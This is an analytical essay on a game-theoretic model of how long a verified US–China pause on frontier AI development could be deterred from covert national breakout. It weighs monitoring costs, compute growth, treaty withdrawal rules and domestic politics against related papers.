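New START's limits outlasted its inspections partly because neither side had much to gain by cheating. A government that secretly kept advancing its AI during a pause might gain a decisive lead, and it could gain that lead faster each year if both countries kept adding chips. Gan's model, published in November 2026, calculates how long a pause could stay worthwhile for both sides under those conditions.

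The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind it. They agree to stop making their AI systems more capable for 36 months, while continuing safety research. At each review date, either government can keep pausing or secretly resume development, which is called a breakout.

### What a pause and a breakout are worth

Gan gives survival a value of 1 and strategic control an additional value of 4, which the two countries split equally unless one breaks out successfully. Developing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A catastrophe wipes out both values. Its probability is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does, and 40 percent if both do.

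| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (C): both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout (T): it advances and the rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race (R): both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting (S): it pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country gains 1.5 more from a joint pause than from a race, and could gain another 0.7 from a breakout that its rival never answers. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own program and the breakout turns into a race, because the rival gets 1.0 from racing but 0.6 from staying paused.

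### The shortest window that works

Let m be the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make against a country that was cheating, and let w be the response window in months. The chance that a cheater gets through the whole window undetected is e^(−mw). A breakout doesn't pay if

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R,

which means that

m ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w = ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w.

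A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But monitoring costs each country 27 × m in the example, and neither will pay more than it gains from the pause. This sets a maximum:

m ≤ (C − R) ÷ 27 = 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556.

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

### Why the window shrinks when the gap doesn't

The follower's window is the time it would need to catch up with a paused leader. This starts at 12 months, twice the follower's six-month lag. Gan assumes that the follower progresses mostly by picking up the leader's methods, and fewer are left to pick up as the gap closes.

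During the pause, neither side's models improve, but installed compute doubles every six months. The extra chips can serve customers, so having them doesn't violate the agreement. A follower that breaks out in month 24 has 16 times as much compute as it had at the start. In the model, quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research runs four times as fast. The follower is still the same distance behind but can now cover that distance in less than half the time.

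| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but its burden would leave both governments worse off than in a race, which has a payoff of 1.0. The next table shows how far some changes to the example would move that date.

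| Change to the example | Pause is supportable until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

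Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Gan models this by lowering the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the value of pausing without changing the value of a breakout. With cheaper monitoring, the limit of 31.8 months comes from the length of the pause, because after that point the scheduled restart would come before a cheating follower could catch up.

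Each month of delay in restarting shortens the pause by about four months. A government that wanted a long pause would therefore need to keep its research teams and software ready to resume, which would also make its own breakout easier.

### Most breakouts would succeed

At the start of the pause, the least monitoring that deters a breakout has a 32 percent chance of detecting one in time, and the average wait for a finding is about 31 months. This is enough to deter cheating because a cheater would gain an extra 0.7 if it succeeded and lose 1.5 if it were caught, so with a 68 percent chance of success it would only break even on average.

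A government that tried to break out anyway, perhaps because it was overconfident or valued victory more than its rival had assumed, would therefore usually succeed. Spending the entire gain from cooperation on monitoring would raise the chance of timely detection only to 49 percent. To keep a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent, monitoring would have to cost less than 8 per unit instead of 27.

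The 68 percent figure assumes the weakest deterrent that would still work, and a real inspection system might do better. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the group's estimate that a covert project under Plan A would have less than a 10 percent chance of victory. The reader objects that China could gain by signing the agreement and cheating even if its project failed, because the agreement would have slowed the United States. Neither a 32 percent nor a 90 percent chance of detection would deter a government that thought this way, unless getting caught also carried a penalty.

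### Rivals that are nearly equal

A lead gives the leader time to respond to cheating, because the follower must close the gap before it can get ahead. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader and relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The pause could not begin at the original cost, but halving the cost would reduce the shortest workable window to 3.45 months, which would allow the pause to begin.

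If the two countries have equally capable models, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead immediately. What matters then is how large a lead would be decisive. Let L be the number of months a secret program needs to build that lead at the start of the pause, and g the monthly growth rate of research capacity. In month d of the pause, the same program would need only

w(d) = ln[1 + (e^(gL) − 1) × e^(−gd)] ÷ g months.

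If a six-month lead is decisive, the countries can never support a pause at the original monitoring cost. If the decisive lead is 12 months, they can support one until month 12.4, and if it is 18 months, until month 22.8.

China is probably closer to the United States than the follower in the main example is to the leader. That follower does its own research only as fast as it could with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, whereas China had about a fifth as much AI computing power as American firms in October 2025. With a fifth of the compute, a six-month lag and no help from the leader's methods, Gan's formulas give a starting window of 8.7 months and a supportable pause of only about five months. Any help from the leader's methods would shorten both.

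### What this implies for Plan A

Plan A's verified pause lasts five years, more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in the main example. The plan would also make the two countries more alike. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a broadly sympathetic critique from July 2026, points out that China would nearly catch up with the United States in compute. China would also catch up in algorithms, because companies would have to publish their new ones.

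But compute would grow more slowly under Plan A. Gan's six-month doubling means fourfold growth a year, roughly what forecasts cited by Epoch AI imply for Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Forethought quotes a forecast from the plan's supplement that compute will grow by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040, or 1.26-fold to twofold. The next table applies the formula for equal rivals to these rates, assuming that a 12-month lead is decisive and everything else in the example stays the same.

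| Yearly growth in compute | Pause is supportable until month |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 12.4 |
| 2-fold | 22 |
| 1.6-fold | 32 |
| 1.26-fold | 60 |
| None | No limit from compute |

The pause would remain supportable for five years only if growth were at the slowest rate in Plan A's range. At a mid-range rate, the pause would stop being worth the monitoring after about two and a half years.

Even that may be optimistic, because it assumes that when the pause began in 2035, a cheater would still need 12 months to gain a decisive lead. By then both countries would have spent years building data centers. Forethought worries that this hardware would speed up an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. According to the essay, the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make such an explosion about five times as fast.

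Compute would have grown about a thousandfold between 2030 and 2035, so an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about three days in 2035. In the example, deterring a breakout that fast would be affordable only if monitoring were more than 70 times cheaper. The three-day estimate is speculative, since nobody has observed an intelligence explosion and a shortage of something other than compute might slow one down. But if it is even roughly right, inspections that take weeks would be far too slow.

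Plan A proposes that each country be able to quickly shut down or destroy the other's data centers. Forethought doubts that a government would do this even if it could, because the other side would retaliate and both would lose much of their economies. The cheating country might also have already copied its new model elsewhere. If the injured government hesitated for a few days while it weighed those losses, it could be too late.

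### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and that the dates are not forecasts. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgment. The window shrank in every version of the model where compute grew, so that result is more robust than any particular date. Small changes in the inputs can move the date by many months. For example, if the leader expected to win 55 percent of control in a race instead of 50 percent, the pause would be supportable only until month 10.8, because the follower would gain less from cooperating.

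The leader might cheat too. The main example assumes that a leader would always need 12 months for a decisive breakout, even though the leader's compute also grows. If that time also shrinks, the pause is supportable only until month 12.4.

The example also assumes that being overtaken, even briefly, is a strategic loss. This makes it too pessimistic if all that matters is who finishes first. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still wins the race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

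The model assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest country. If they raised a convincing false alarm once every eight years on average, an honest pause would have about an 18 percent chance of ending because of one within 18.9 months. The model also leaves out Coe and Vaynman's objection that inspections give away secrets. If that exposure lowered either country's payoff by more than 0.64, the remaining benefit would be too small to justify monitoring even on the first day.

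A pause can fail to hold because a race is too risky or not risky enough. Gan also ran the game with the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a full race has an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. At those risks, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would deter nobody. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat believable, and the pause can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk of a race is 28 percent, the threat works from the start, but avoiding the race has too little benefit for the pause to hold for more than a few days.

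Even when all the conditions hold, a race remains an equilibrium, so the two countries might never start a pause. The dates are only the latest at which they could sustain one under each set of inputs.

### When self-interest is enough

A pause might not need deterrence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once, without inspectors, whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. There is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both if a state that raced wins, and no chance if a state that paused develops superintelligence first. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe can be greater than 1.

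The paper's formulas give three outcomes for two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest where capability largely determines who wins. If the loss from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both race. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each wants to match the other's choice, so the outcome depends on trust. Unequal rivals can reach a fourth outcome, in which the leader pauses while the laggard races. If the leader would win nine times out of ten when both make the same choice, this happens when the loss is between about 1 and 3.7 times the value of winning.

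The two models differ mainly on whether an unanswered breakout is worth more than a joint pause. Gan assumes it is, using an example in which a country gets 5 for winning, 1 for losing safely and 0 for a catastrophe. A catastrophe is therefore only 1 point worse than a safe loss, while winning is 4 points better. Roussel and colleagues let a catastrophe be many times worse. Gan's assumption suits a government that sees defeat as nearly as bad as extinction, while Roussel and colleagues' suits one that sees extinction as much worse.

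Changing one number in Gan's example has a similar effect. If the risk from one country advancing alone were above 34 percent instead of 20, an unanswered breakout would be worth less than a joint pause. Inspectors would then mainly have to reassure each government that the other was pausing. This could still be demanding, because at a risk of 35 percent, pausing is the better choice only for a government that is about 92 percent sure its rival is pausing too.

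The models also give conflicting results for equal rivals. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a joint pause is easiest to sustain between equals, because a laggard has the most to gain from cutting corners. In Gan's, equality is dangerous because a rival can run out of time to respond. That can't happen in Roussel and colleagues' game, which has a single move.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' fear of losing control of AI is growing, and cite opinion polls, experts' statements, the Bletchley summit and new AI safety institutes. Their examples of government action date from 2023 and 2024, and the US has since revoked one of them, an executive order. Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The paper shows that self-interested states won't inevitably race, but not that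 today's governments fear a catastrophe enough to stop.

### Slowing the growth of chips

The most direct way to extend a pause is to stop adding compute. In Gan's model, the follower's window would then stay at 12 months, and the monitoring needed at the start would remain sufficient. Compute growth may slow somewhat even without a treaty. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that worldwide growth will fall from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

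Forethought leans toward banning new chips and plants at first while letting software improve slowly. Governments that started this way could add chips later if they found they could catch cheaters quickly enough, whereas it would be very hard to demolish data centers they had spent years building. That seems a strong argument for starting with a cap, although a cap would deprive customers of computing power and chipmakers of sales.

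But better software leaks more easily to secret projects than better hardware does. Forethought also thinks it is probably safer to make AI more capable with larger models whose reasoning people can read than with smaller models whose reasoning they can't. A cap on chips would not stop better algorithms from shortening the window.

A long pause would therefore have to cover research too, as the MIRI draft does. The draft relies on monitoring a small number of skilled people, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that AI systems are likely to take over much of the research. Inspectors couldn't interview those systems as they do people, so they would have to look for the computing power the systems used.

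### Reviews and short terms

Regular reviews could tighten the inspection standard as the window shrinks. A rule that inspectors must detect a breakout within a year works at the start of Gan's pause. A year later, the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so inspectors could find a breakout after ten months, meet the standard, and still be too late. The agreement could instead set a detection deadline for each stage and require development to restart if inspectors couldn't meet the next one.

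Short terms can also protect a paused leader, because a cheating follower can't get ahead if the scheduled restart comes before it can catch up. In the main example, the first term could last 12 months and the second about eight and a half, and each later term would have to be shorter. But a secret program could continue from one term into the next while its government voted for renewal, so short terms help only if each renewal includes a search thorough enough to find a hidden program. They don't protect equal rivals, because a cheater that starts level needs no time to catch up.

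Finke also points out that if developers expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse, they will spend its last months preparing to expand, and companies will know exactly when to lobby against renewal. A long or permanent pause has problems too. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, Plan A's designers expect a complete pause to collapse within a few years or decades, and they think a longer pause would give secret projects more chance to succeed.

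An agreement could instead end when AI becomes safe enough to develop, but governments would have to agree on how to tell. Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties, including START, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. A council of experts could judge the risk, but a government might disagree with it about which dangers matter or how much caution they justify. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but the risk may be no lower by then.

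As a compromise, Finke recommends that the parties set a fixed first period and create an organization at its start to specify the conditions for resuming development once the period ends. This would postpone the hardest argument without leaving it until the last day. Repeated renewal might also strengthen cooperation, because a government that cheated would lose the benefits of future terms. Gan acknowledges this possibility but models only one review at a time.

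### Leaving by the rules

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can leave a treaty that has no exit clause if every party consents, if the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A party can also invoke a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, within strict limits. For AI, Finke thinks this would most likely happen when a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. A state can also leave in practice even if its legal right to do so is disputed. The United Nations doesn't recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, but North Korea has tested nuclear weapons anyway.

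A lawful exit is much less dangerous than a breakout. If the departing government keeps admitting inspectors during a notice period, its rival has time to prepare, and both resume the race from where they paused. An agreement that is easy to leave openly may also reduce the temptation to cheat. Finke warns that a government is more likely to violate an agreement that restricts its freedom too much.

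Finke suggests four months' notice of withdrawal, based on a scenario in which an outside state obtains enough chips and starts building a data center for them. The fastest construction so far took around four months. In a sample of 86 international agreements, 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less. But in a two-party pause, the rival already has its data centers, so the notice only has to cover the time it takes to restart research. Two years' notice, as in the Washington Naval Treaty, would probably be too long for a government that feared a third country was about to overtake it.

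### New governments, same promise

A five-year pause would span at least one American presidential inauguration. A pause of 18.9 months could fit within a single term if it began early enough. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single actor but acknowledge that the US president's party is also playing a domestic game, in which a decision that helps it win the next election may harm the country in the long run.

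A new president who thought a race was less dangerous could undo the agreement, even if the other country had complied fully. In the main example, both governments think a race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If one of them put the chance below about 27 percent, with every other number unchanged, the burden of monitoring strong enough to deter a breakout would outweigh the pause's benefit to that government, even on the first day.

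Ratification gives only limited protection against withdrawal. A US treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which would be hard to win for limits on a leading American industry. A president could sign an executive agreement without that vote, but a successor could drop it just as easily. President Obama joined the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without a Senate vote, and President Trump left it in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Presidents have also withdrawn from Senate-approved treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019.

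China's legislature would almost certainly ratify whatever the country's leaders signed, but it would also be unlikely to stop them from abandoning the agreement if they changed their minds. Each government would therefore have to judge how long the other's current and future leaders would want the pause.

Laws could make leaving an agreement slower and more visible. Congress could fund inspections for several years, require American companies to admit inspectors, and require the president to report to it before restarting a prohibited project. A president with support in Congress could get these laws repealed, but the debate would give China some warning. China has no comparable public process, so the United States would need to rely more on inspectors for warning.

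According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A's designers estimated a 48 percent chance that their agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were spread evenly, the chance in any five-year period would be about 28 percent. Friedman objects that the plan assumes the political change it needs to work. The same objection applies to Gan's model, which keeps both governments' preferences fixed while the chips accumulate.
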